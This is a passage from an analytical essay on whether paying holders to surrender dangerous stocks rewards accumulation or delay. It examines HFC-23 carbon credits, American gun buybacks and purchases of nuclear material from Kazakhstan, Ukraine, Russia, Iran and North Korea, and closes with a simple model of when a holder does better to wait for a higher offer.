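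Those buyers feared a restriction and had no reason to expect a payment, so the rush was not moral hazard. A promise to buy the guns back would probably have made the rush worse, because people could have bought a gun without fear of losing the whole price. Kremer and Willis say the problem disappears if the tax applies retroactively from the day it is announced. The equivalent in a removal program is to pay only for stock acquired by a cut-off date.

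A government could also announce that it will never pay again, but holders may not believe it, because once a dangerous stock exists, buying it may still be the government's best option. William Perry came close to admitting this after the Kazakh purchase. Kremer and Willis cite a similar example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which people build houses on a floodplain because they expect the government to protect them once they are built.

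### Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Testing the objection requires knowing how much stock holders would have had without the payment. Outsiders can only estimate this for a state such as Iran. The behaviour of chemical plants that earned carbon credits is much easier to study, because the plants had to report their production in detail.

The plants make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for some plastics. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that plants normally release unless somebody requires or pays them to destroy it. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. They could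 sell the credits to polluters in richer countries. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned about 11,700 credits.

This differs from buying an old stockpile, since the plants were continually making new gas. But they controlled how much they made and were paid for each unit they destroyed, so they could make more gas to earn more money, as the objection describes.

The payment far exceeded the cost of destroying the gas. *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a paper by the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), put that cost at $4 to $6 per kilogram of HFC-23. At $5 a credit, destroying a kilogram earned about $58. After paying for destruction, a plant would make $1.50 on its waste for every kilogram of refrigerant it produced, or $3.17 if credits sold for $10. The refrigerant sold for $1 to $2 per kilogram, so the waste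 could be worth more than the product. In 2008 the price of a credit peaked above €24, while destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) explain in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that a plant can adjust its process to make less waste and more refrigerant, so making more waste means giving up some refrigerant. If an extra kilogram of waste HFC-23 uses up about a kilogram of refrigerant, it costs the plant $1 to $2 to make and brings in more than $50 when destroyed. China took 65% of the revenue in tax, but that would still have left about $14, so Premise 3 was true by a wide margin.

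The regulators recognised the danger and tried to limit how much gas could qualify. Under the revised rules, a plant's yearly quota was its highest annual refrigerant output in three years between 2000 and 2004, multiplied by its lowest waste rate in those years or by 3%, whichever was lower. New plants got no credits. Gas above the quota earned nothing, so premise 4 was false for any large expansion. But a plant would lose credits if its waste rate fell below the historical figure, so it had a reason to keep the rate up.

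Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for stricter rules, analysed 163 monitoring reports. Eleven plants ran with a waste rate at or just above the figure that earned the most credits. Most of their rates had varied much more in earlier years, so it is unlikely that they all got there by accident.

Two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, used up their quota early and then could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both had a much lower waste rate in that period. One got down to 1.1%, while the lowest yearly rate any plant had reported for 2000 to 2004 was 1.64%. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reports the same pattern, but from the same set of registered projects.

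Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its quota, then cut production and shut down in April 2008. It started up again on 1 May, the first day of the new crediting year. A plant with a fixed amount of refrigerant to sell might also stop once it had made enough, but that amount would be unlikely to match the quota.

Some plants did not collect as much money as they could have. For several years, two made less refrigerant than the rules would have credited, and three sometimes let their waste rate fall below the most profitable level. Their managers may not have understood the incentive, or may not have wanted to create a greenhouse gas just to burn it.

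According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, the World Bank defended the projects by saying that plants outside the scheme were less efficient, including newer ones in developing countries. That is a fair reply to comparisons between different plants, but it doesn't explain why the same plant produced less waste when that waste earned no money.

The evidence for moral hazard is therefore good, although the most direct evidence comes from only two plants. Most of the evidence is of plants keeping their waste rates high rather than raising them. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) studied 12 plants, 11 of them in China. The average waste rate was 3.2% in 2002, before the plants' owners knew about the scheme, and 2.83% in 2012. Without the credits, it would probably have fallen further.

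Some plants may have pushed up their production figures even before the first payment. The regulators announced the scheme in 2003 but based quotas on production through 2004, which gave managers a year or more to do it. Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found plants doing this.

Munnings and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scheme probably did little damage on balance. Demand for refrigerant was growing, while each plant's quota stayed fixed. A plant that installed an incinerator destroyed nearly all its waste, including waste above the quota, which earned no credits. They estimate that these unpaid reductions nearly equalled the credits for reductions that were not real. In the example of 1,000 units, it is as if the government paid for 300 units that existed only because of the program but got another 300 for nothing.

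This result depends on a forecast of what the plants would have done without credits. The highest of the three forecasts of developing-country emissions that Munnings and colleagues used was 73% above the lowest, and nobody can check which was right. Their result is consistent with the evidence for moral hazard, because a program that caps the amount that qualifies can cause some accumulation and still remove more than it pays for.

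None of this shows that owners used the payments to replace what they had destroyed. The plants kept making waste because their owners could sell the next batch of credits, however they spent the money from the last one. An owner could have spent that money on a new refrigerant plant, but the monitoring reports covered only gas, so they would not show it.

### What happened in Russia without a cap

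Four Russian plants show what can happen without the cap. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for industrialised countries in which the host government could approve projects and issue credits without international oversight. Two sites, one in Perm and one in the Kirov region, each had a plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). SF6 is used in electrical equipment and, tonne for tonne, warms the climate 23,900 times as much as carbon dioxide.

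Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that three of the plants at first had safeguards against creating waste to earn credits, and the fourth never did. In June 2011, when credits were selling for more than €10, the projects dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010. Kollmuss and colleagues report that, starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste jumped to levels the plants had never reached and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of useful product, not from higher production.

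Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of their credits for the periods without safeguards. If so, buyers paid three to five times the price of a credit for each tonne of real reduction.

This case supports the accumulation objection more strongly than any other. At three of the plants, the owners and gases stayed the same, and the payment was already well above the cost of making more waste. The amount of gas that could qualify for payment then changed, and waste rose almost immediately. After that change, all four premises of the objection were true.

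Some of the extra gas may have been reported but never produced. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the Perm site produced waste SF6 at 16.9% of the rate of useful SF6 between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before it could earn credits. But the owner developed that project only in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so it is very unlikely to have increased waste in 2008 to earn them, unless it expected to be able to claim them later. Claimed reductions from the two SF6 projects were also 93 to 199 tonnes a year, although Russia had never reported emissions of more than 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007. Some HFC-23 reports showed a plant burning more gas than it produced.

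Imaginary stock costs the buyer as much as stock that holders acquired to get the payment, but it is less dangerous because nobody can steal or release it.

Regulators of the larger scheme later cut the maximum waste rate they would credit to 1%. This was below the 1.1% one plant had reached when it had nothing to gain from waste, so plants could no longer profit from producing extra waste. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits after April 2013. According to EIA, an environmental campaign group, global emissions of the gas reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, and since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that join it to capture and destroy the gas.

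### Gun buybacks in American cities

Baltimore ran the first American gun buyback in 1974. The police paid $50 for any gun, asked no questions and collected about 13,500 guns for $660,000. When the police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration refused. It argued that people would buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police, and that the program would encourage manufacturers to make more handguns. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) recounts the episode and adds that murders and gun assaults in the city rose by more than half afterwards, though a rise in one city is weak evidence of what caused it.

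Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, supplied a fuller theory. As Ferrazares and colleagues summarise it, repeated buybacks lower the cost of owning a gun because the owner can count on selling it later. Suppose a new gun costs $500 and a buyer sees a 50% chance of eventually getting $100 for it from the police. The gun in effect costs $450, so somebody who thinks it is worth $460 will now buy it, which is moral hazard. Mullin also suggested that sellers might replace their guns, spending the payment on newer and more effective ones. Others might stockpile because they take repeated buybacks as a sign of stricter laws to come. Like the people who bought guns after Sandy Hook, they would be acting out of fear of a restriction.

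A city that buys back guns has the further problem that more can come from elsewhere. In a textbook example by the economists Cowen and Tabarrok, Washington, D.C., can draw on so many low-quality guns from the rest of the country that their price stays at $84 however many the city buys. Ordinary buyers in Washington therefore pay the same price and buy as many guns as before, so the buyback doesn't make guns scarcer in the city.

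Most American buybacks have paid too little for people to profit from buying guns just to hand them in. Ferrazares and colleagues found 339 buybacks between 1991 and 2015, which usually paid $25 to $450 a gun, while a used gun can easily cost more than $500. Premise 3 is therefore false for most good guns, though it may be true for bad ones. In one survey, about a quarter of sellers said the guns they handed in did not work properly.

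Premise 1 is also doubtful, because about half of the cities held only one buyback. Worcester, Massachusetts, held 14, so people there had much more reason to expect another. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) observe that programs usually last only weeks or months, partly because of the incentives a longer program would create. Premises 2 and 4 seem much more plausible, because cities generally paid for each gun, and staff who ask no questions cannot tell whether a gun was inherited or bought the week before.

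Ferrazares and colleagues then compared changes in crime in cities that held buybacks with changes in cities that did not, using records from 245 police agencies that each served at least 50,000 people. The sample included 94 buybacks in 43 cities. They found no fall in gun crime, and in the version published in 2025 they could rule out a drop of more than 1.2% in the first year with 95% confidence. National death records showed no fall in gun murders or suicides either.

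Gun crime rose by about 7% in the first two months after a buyback, which amounted to at most two extra crimes. A stricter statistical test suggested that a difference this large would turn up about 15% of the time even if buybacks had no effect. A separate analysis compared each of 37 cities with a blend of similar cities that had no buyback. Gun crime fell significantly at some point afterwards in four cities and rose significantly in 12.

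These results suggest that city buybacks don't reduce crime, but they don't show that buybacks lead people to acquire guns. The study counted crimes and deaths, and gun crime could stay the same because sellers replaced their guns, because the sellers were never likely to commit crimes, or because the police bought too few guns to matter.

The last explanation is probably sufficient by itself. The median buyback collected four guns for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans have about 1.2 guns each, so it removed roughly one gun in 3,000. A 2014 buyback in Somerville, Massachusetts, collected 15 guns, though residents had held 1,593 gun permits two years earlier. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, points out that so few guns change hands that any benefits could escape notice. Moral hazard could escape notice too, because crime statistics would not reveal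 it if people had bought 50 extra guns to sell at a typical buyback.

There is somewhat more evidence of replacement, though it is mostly indirect. In several surveys that Ferrazares and colleagues cite, more than half of sellers still had another gun at home. News reports describe a few sellers who said they were trading up to a better weapon, but nobody has counted how many did so.

Replacement is harder when the law forbids people to buy the same thing again. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned several kinds of gun, including self-loading rifles and pump shotguns, and paid owners to hand them in. It collected more than 640,000, about a fifth of the country's privately owned guns. An owner who gave up a self-loading rifle could not lawfully use the money to buy another, but could still buy a type of gun that remained legal.

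## Whether payments for nuclear material rewarded accumulation

Three Russian chemical plants made far more waste gas once the limit on credits was gone. Most sellers of nuclear material could not have made more of it. Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant, and a university with a research reactor depended on a foreign government for all its fuel. Iran and North Korea could make more, so they are a better test of whether payment leads holders to accumulate, but it is much harder to say what anybody paid them for.

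### Holders that could not make more

According to RFE/RL, the uranium at the Ulba plant had sat unused since 1981, a decade before Kazakhstan became independent. The Kazakh government could not have produced more to sell at any price, so premise 4 (that holders can still acquire units that will qualify) was false. At most, the prospect of payment could have given it a reason to search old warehouses for other forgotten material, which the US government would have welcomed.

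Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and wanted compensation for the uranium in them. Under the settlement Timbie describes, the United States advanced Russia $160 million, or about $84,000 per warhead. Russia used the money to send Ukraine reactor fuel and repaid the advance with uranium from dismantled warheads. Timbie considers the compensation crucial to Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons, along with security assurances and help with dismantling. Ukraine bargained hard, but over warheads that Soviet factories had already built.

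Research reactors fail the test in several ways. Operators in rich countries paid to return their used American fuel, so premise 3 (that the expected payment covers the cost of a further unit) was false for them. Operators elsewhere got free transport, which gave them no reason to acquire more fuel. Replacing the fuel was also difficult, because fresh HEU came from the same governments that were trying to recover it, and the Russian program required operators to close their reactors or convert them to LEU. The Vinca Institute's $5 million was a lump sum that would not have grown if the institute had found another ten kilograms.

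An operator might still have kept HEU it no longer needed in the hope of a grant, which would also be moral hazard. But the operators of the reactors in Mexico and Jamaica kept their HEU because it still worked as fuel.

The objection that payments reward accumulation therefore does not apply to these purchases and removals. But they are weak evidence against it, because they provide little information about a government that owns an enrichment plant.

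### Russia and the uranium from its warheads

Russia owned enrichment plants and was selling HEU from its weapons program for billions of dollars, but it had little reason to make more. The agreement covered 500 tonnes, while by Timbie's account the Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 tonnes for weapons. Russia therefore already had several hundred tonnes that it had no contract to sell, and any new HEU would have added to that surplus. Premise 2, that the payment rises with the amount held, was false beyond the first 500 tonnes.

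American trade law added another limit. The 1992 settlement of the dumping case let in enrichment from warhead uranium without a quota but restricted other new sales of Russian uranium. This made it essential to know where the uranium came from. American monitors visited the four Russian plants that processed it and watched workers cut metal from weapon components into chips, burn the chips to oxide and dilute the purified product. At two plants, instruments on the outside of the pipes continuously measured the enrichment and flow of the gas entering and leaving the mixing point.

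If Russia had tried to pass off new HEU as old, making 30 tonnes of it, a year's deliveries, would have taken about 5.8 million SWU. Diluting it would have taken another 4 million, because Russia had to enrich the material it blended in. The resulting fuel would have contained only about 5.5 million SWU. At the original contract prices, and counting the natural uranium, Russia would have made money only if it could enrich for less than about $54 per SWU, compared with the $82.10 it received. The monitoring mattered because Russian centrifuges may well have been that cheap to run.

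In 2000, Russia tried to add newly made fuel to the deal, which suggests that looser rules about the material's origin would have attracted new production. However, that fuel was low-enriched and not dangerous in the same way.

### Iran's deals of 2013 and 2015

Iran began enriching uranium years before anyone offered to buy or exchange its stock. It first agreed to reduce the stock for money in the interim deal of November 2013. Iran promised to dilute half of its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20% and convert the rest to oxide, which is harder to enrich further. In return it got access to $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments, some of which depended on progress with the dilution. The Washington Institute's *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026) recommends the deal's limited and carefully specified terms as a model for later negotiations.

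The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. It could dilute the excess or sell it at international prices in return for natural uranium. On 28 December 2015 a ship took about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. Kazakhstan supplied some of the natural uranium Iran got in exchange, and Norway helped pay for it.

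Iran's shipment was worth no more than about $11 million at the market prices of late 2015, which were roughly $90 per kilogram of natural uranium and $60 per SWU. Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.5% takes about eight kilograms of natural uranium and four SWU to make. Iran's main reward was relief from sanctions, which the US Treasury estimated would give it about $50 billion in usable foreign reserves.

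The sanctions relief did not depend on how much uranium Iran shipped out. If Iran had held five tonnes more, it would have had to ship five tonnes more, probably for the same relief. So the deal gave a state a reason to have an enrichment program to trade away, but little reason to add to its stock once negotiations had started. However, a larger stock shortens the time needed to make a bomb, which may make the other side more anxious to settle.

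### The heavy water purchase

The 2015 agreement also covered heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can be good at producing plutonium. Iran could keep 130 tonnes at first and had to offer any excess for export at international prices.

In April 2016 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy 32 tonnes of heavy water from Iran, reportedly for $8.6 million, or about $269 a kilogram. Paul Ryan, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the purchase would subsidise Iran's nuclear program, and Senator Tom Cotton tried to ban further purchases. The government replied that the deal would take the material out of Iran and supply American laboratories and manufacturers that needed it. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, also wanted to show other buyers that Iran's heavy water was of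 good quality and safe to buy. He said the United States did not intend to be a regular customer.

The critics had a stronger case about heavy water than about the uranium exchange. Iran expected to be able to export its excess, would be paid by the tonne, and had a working plant that could make more. Only premise 3 is in doubt, because Iran did not publish the cost of making another tonne. Iran was evidently still making more heavy water than it could keep. Inspectors found it less than a tonne over the limit in February 2016 and again in November, and it then sent 11 tonnes to Oman to wait for a buyer.

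Moniz's reply did not address the incentive to produce more heavy water. Finding other customers for a product makes it more attractive to produce, whoever the first customer was. Limiting Iran's annual production, rather than its stockpile, would have removed that incentive.

But the harm was probably slight. The extra heavy water was leaving the country, and Iran had already removed the core of the reactor it was meant for and filled that core with concrete. The payment was also too small to explain why a state would keep producing heavy water. Iran may have kept the plant running for the jobs, expertise or prestige, and sold the excess because the agreement required it to.

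### The growth of the 60% stock

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and restored sanctions, although Iran had been complying, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps. It resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and started enriching to 60% that April, days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant.

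The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated the stock every few months:

| Date of estimate or report | Uranium enriched to 60% |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 33 kg |
| February 2023 | 88 kg |
| February 2024 | 122 kg |
| February 2025 | 275 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 441 kg |

By the formulas for enrichment, enriching uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that Iran's stock of 60% uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had no reactor that needed uranium enriched to that level; its power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

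Iran's production rose unevenly. In mid-2023, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a prisoner exchange, it fell from about nine kilograms a month to about three. As part of the exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar in September. Washington and Qatar blocked Iran from using the money in October, after the Hamas attack on Israel, and by the end of November Iran was again making about nine kilograms a month. In December 2024, soon after the IAEA's board censured Iran, production rose to more than 30 kilograms a month.

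Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Much of the enriched uranium appears to have survived in tunnels at Isfahan.

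### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The day before, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between Washington and Tehran, had told American media that Iran was offering to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%, according to DeCamp's *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026). The United States was then demanding that Iran send the uranium abroad.

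On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) quotes the memorandum's uranium clause, which sets "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Iran could therefore keep the diluted product at home. Kazakhstan had offered to store the uranium at the Ulba plant, according to RFE/RL, but the clause did not require Iran to accept. The two governments left the future of Iranian enrichment to a final agreement, which they were to reach within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the deadline.

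China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarises what Iran would get. The US Treasury would issue waivers for oil exports immediately on signing, and Washington would make Iran's frozen funds available by a procedure still to be negotiated. Washington would lift all sanctions on a timetable in the final agreement. It would also draw up a plan with its regional partners to provide at least $300 billion for reconstruction and economic development, which could take effect only after a final agreement. Before the signing, American officials stressed that the draft would waive sanctions, not permanently end them, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

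The $300 billion is not really a price for the 441 kilograms of uranium, because in the same memorandum Iran agreed to stop fighting and let ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. Much of the money was also meant to repair war damage. Dividing the full sum by the weight of the uranium gives $680 million a kilogram, while the formulas for enrichment put its commercial value between $14,000 and $54,000 a kilogram, depending on the market. Nobody has said how much of the $300 billion Washington would have offered for the uranium alone, and it may have been none.

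Down-blending inside Iran would also be a weaker form of removal than the 2015 shipment. If Iran diluted its 60% uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium, it would have nearly nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium that still contained about three-quarters of the original enrichment work. If Iran had working centrifuges, it could then make HEU again much faster than from natural uranium. The value of the dilution therefore depends on the enrichment limits that the memorandum postponed.

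Very little of this had happened by December 2026. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, but the 60 days ended in mid-August without a final agreement. On 1 September the IAEA reported that its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dated from 13 June 2025 and that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

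Vice President JD Vance proposed direct talks with Iran in a letter. On 31 October the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money", and he told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports both statements and interprets Trump's to mean that he does not plan to pursue an agreement. Trump's remark about the money also suggests that Iran had still not received at least some of its frozen funds.

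The next day the IAEA told its member states that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked for access as soon as possible. The agency had not inspected any Iranian site except Bushehr since June 2025. According to the Associated Press, Iran had told the agency earlier in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack the country. Nobody outside Iran can therefore confirm that Iran has diluted any of the uranium, or that it has not made more.

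### North Korea's freeze

While the American team was packing uranium at Ulba in October 1994, the United States signed a different kind of deal with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its small plutonium-producing reactor and its reprocessing plant, which separated plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it would get two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, built by an international consortium, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

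The oil deliveries were closer to rent than to a purchase. North Korea kept its plants, and it kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, in storage under inspection. The oil would keep coming only as long as the freeze lasted. The amount did not depend on how much plutonium North Korea had, so an extra kilogram would have earned it nothing. A second reprocessing plant might have earned it more, because a government paid for a freeze can ask for more when it has more capacity to freeze.

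Both sides complained. The oil often came late, and the consortium never finished the power reactors. Meanwhile, North Korea sought equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the inspectors at the frozen plants were not monitoring that effort. The United States confronted North Korea about it in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, separated the plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in 2006.

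Critics such as Senator John McCain had called the deal appeasement from the start. After the test, the United States and four other countries offered North Korea up to a million tonnes of fuel oil, or aid of equal value, to shut down and disable the same reactor. That deal collapsed too, and in 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he was tired of "buying the same horse twice".

Gates's complaint is fair, but it is about North Korea keeping what it had been paid to give up, and it does not show that North Korea built its reactors in order to be paid. North Korea started up the small reactor in 1986, eight years before the Agreed Framework, and was already building the two larger ones in the 1980s. The freeze stopped construction of those two, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them. For about eight years, the payment greatly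 reduced the amount of plutonium North Korea would otherwise have made. The best evidence that payment encouraged accumulation is the enrichment program, which may have been an attempt to keep a weapons option while collecting the oil. However, North Korea did not need the oil to start that program, and might have wanted a second route to a bomb even without a deal.

### Material made to be traded

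The dispute over rewarding proliferators, states that seek nuclear weapons, is largely about motive. If Iran enriched uranium to 60% because it expected to trade the uranium for sanctions relief, earlier deals encouraged it to do so and the next deal will encourage it again. If it had other reasons, a government that pays for the uranium is buying a stock that would exist anyway. The worry about encouraging proliferators also made American officials reluctant to reward Belarus for giving up its highly enriched uranium.

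Several facts favour the first reading. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% in a law whose title described it as a plan to lift sanctions. Iran increased production in public steps that it said it could reverse, and for years it let inspectors measure the result. A state that wants to trade its uranium needs the other side to know what it has, whereas a state secretly building a bomb would have good reasons to hide it. The 2023 slowdown also fits, since it coincided with a negotiation over money and ended soon after Iran lost access to that money. *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) reports that analysts saw the June memorandum as a return to trading nuclear limits for sanctions relief and oil waivers.

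But a government may bargain with a stock that it didn't build up for that purpose. Iran built its first enrichment plants in secret, which would be odd if it meant to bargain with them. According to Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, CBS News reported that American intelligence agencies believe Iran wanted to be on the threshold of a nuclear weapon without having one. That position might deter an enemy even if nobody offered to pay Iran to give it up. The Arms Control Association adds that Iran's leaders regard their nuclear activities as a right under the Nonproliferation Treaty, and that neither sanctions nor bombs have persuaded them to give it up. Some of the largest increases also followed sabotage and a censure, so anger or fear could explain them just as easily as a desire for payment.

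A government that accumulates uranium in order to trade it should behave differently from one that wants a weapons option. The first should produce more when a deal looks likely and a larger stock would improve its terms, produce less when a deal looks hopeless, and sell when it is offered more than the stock is worth. The second should refuse to go below a certain amount at any price, keep paying for equipment that makes the option quicker to use, and care more about threats than about offers. Records of what Iranian leaders told each other about the uranium would be better evidence of their motive than the government's behaviour, but historians may have to wait decades for them.

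The limited evidence points both ways. Trump's withdrawal in 2018 must have made Iran less confident of being paid, which by the formula should have reduced accumulation, but Iran accumulated more. However, the new sanctions also made relief more valuable, so the incentive to accumulate could have grown even though payment was less likely. Iran may have slowed down in 2023 to reduce the risk of an attack as well as to get access to the $6 billion.

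Iran probably built its enrichment program mainly for status, security and the option of a weapon, and then chose the pace and level of enrichment after 2019 partly to put pressure on Washington. If so, the expectation of a deal had little to do with why Iran built centrifuges, but it may explain a good part of the 441 kilograms.

### What accumulation gained Iran

Even if Iran accumulated uranium in order to trade it, the strategy may still have lost money. Suppose sanctions cost a country $10 billion a year for eight years, and it then gives up its uranium for $50 billion. If the uranium was the only reason for the sanctions, the country lost $80 billion to get $50 billion, a net loss of $30 billion. If it would have faced the same sanctions anyway, over its missiles or its support for armed groups, the whole $50 billion is a gain from accumulating.

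For Iran the true figure lies somewhere between those extremes, and no one can say where, because the United States has imposed sanctions on it for many reasons over more than 40 years. Much of the money was also Iran's own. Returning frozen oil revenue leaves Iran better off than it was just before a deal, but not better off than if nobody had frozen the money. The $300 billion would have been different if it had arrived, because it included money that Iran had never owned.

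War makes it even harder to calculate whether Iran gained by accumulating enriched uranium. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 wrecked much of its nuclear program and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. If the uranium provoked the attacks, these losses count against accumulating it, and they surely outweigh anything Iran has received so far. But Israel and the United States had other disputes with Iran, and some Iranians may believe the attacks came because the country stopped short of a bomb. Another government could conclude from the same events that accumulating enriched uranium does a country far more harm than good, or that it should finish the weapon before anyone makes an offer.

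## Why some holders refuse or wait for a better offer

Iran could enrich more uranium while it waited for a deal. Most holders of nuclear material cannot add to their stock, but they can refuse to give it up. The second objection to paying for removal is that it encourages them to wait, because a buyer who has paid once may pay more next time.

Around 2005 the United States offered the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology in eastern Ukraine a $4 million research facility in exchange for about 75 kilograms of uranium, most of it enriched to 90%. The offer was worth about $53,000 a kilogram, more than twice the commercial value of $22,000. The institute hardly used the uranium, but it did not take the offer.

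### Four motives for refusing

The simplest reason to refuse is that the stock is worth more to the holder than the offer. A laboratory that earns $1 million a year from experiments with highly enriched uranium (HEU) won't give up the material for a single payment of $2 million, even if no better offer will follow.

A holder may instead expect the price to rise. It would sell today if it expected no further offers, but it has seen other holders get more by waiting, or it can tell that the buyer is getting anxious.

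Sometimes the buyer needs every unit. Suppose a government thinks that clearing ten institutes of HEU is worth $50 million, because it could then stop worrying about the country, while clearing nine is worth only $20 million. Once nine have sold, the government would gain $30 million from the last purchase, so the last institute can ask for nearly that much even if its uranium is just like the others'. Every institute would therefore like to wait until the others have sold, and perhaps none will sell. If each purchase were worth $5 million regardless of the others, the last institute could get no more than $5 million and would have no reason to wait.

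Finally, keeping the stock may bring the holder aid and attention. Foreign governments pay for fences and alarms at a site that holds uranium, and officials in the capital return its director's calls. All of this may end when the uranium is removed.

Outsiders will find these motives hard to tell apart, because a director who hopes for more money has every reason to say that the uranium is vital to science. They can learn more from how the holder responds when the offer changes. A higher price will persuade a scientist who has a real use for the stock, but it may convince a speculator that a third offer is coming. The speculator will accept a credible final offer, which won't change the scientist's mind.

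### When waiting pays

A holder does better to wait if:

benefit of keeping the stock for another period + discounted expected later offer > today's offer

A holder who waits for a better offer keeps whatever the stock brings in meanwhile, including aid, minus the cost of guarding it. The holder estimates the later offer by averaging over everything it thinks might happen, then discounts that estimate because money next year is worth less than money now.

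Suppose a buyer offers an institute $4 million for its uranium. Keeping the uranium for another year would bring the institute $300,000 after costs. The director thinks the offer is equally likely to rise to $6 million next year or stay at $4 million, so the expected later offer is $5 million. At 10% interest, that is worth $4.55 million today. Adding the $300,000 makes waiting worth $4.85 million, so the institute waits.

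Now suppose there is still an even chance of a $6 million offer next year, but otherwise the buyer will walk away for good. The expected later offer falls to $3 million, which is worth $2.73 million today. Waiting is then worth only $3.03 million, so the institute sells. The chance of getting $6 million is the same in both cases, but waiting is more attractive in the first because today's offer will still be available next year.

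A holder may also refuse an offer that it never expects to improve. If $4 million is always available, an institute that gets $300,000 a year from its uranium should sell, because a year's delay costs it about $364,000. But one that gets $500,000 a year should keep the uranium until somebody offers at least $5.5 million. Each extra $100,000 a year adds $1.1 million to the lowest price the institute should accept. A foreign government that pays for better security at a site may therefore raise the later price of removing the uranium, if the holder values the money and expects it to continue.

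### A buyer who cannot make a final offer

A final offer is easy to recommend but harder for the buyer to stick to. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) is the classic analysis of a seller with the same problem. Coase asked what price a supplier would charge if it owned the entire stock of a good that never wears out. VoxEU gives the example of a monopolist who owns all the land in the United States.

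The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains that a monopolist who sells some of its land at a high price and holds back the rest could then earn more by selling the rest at a lower price, because earlier buyers would not get a refund. Buyers can anticipate the lower price and wait for it. The monopolist's current sales therefore compete with its own later sales, and if it can change prices quickly, it has to start at the competitive price.

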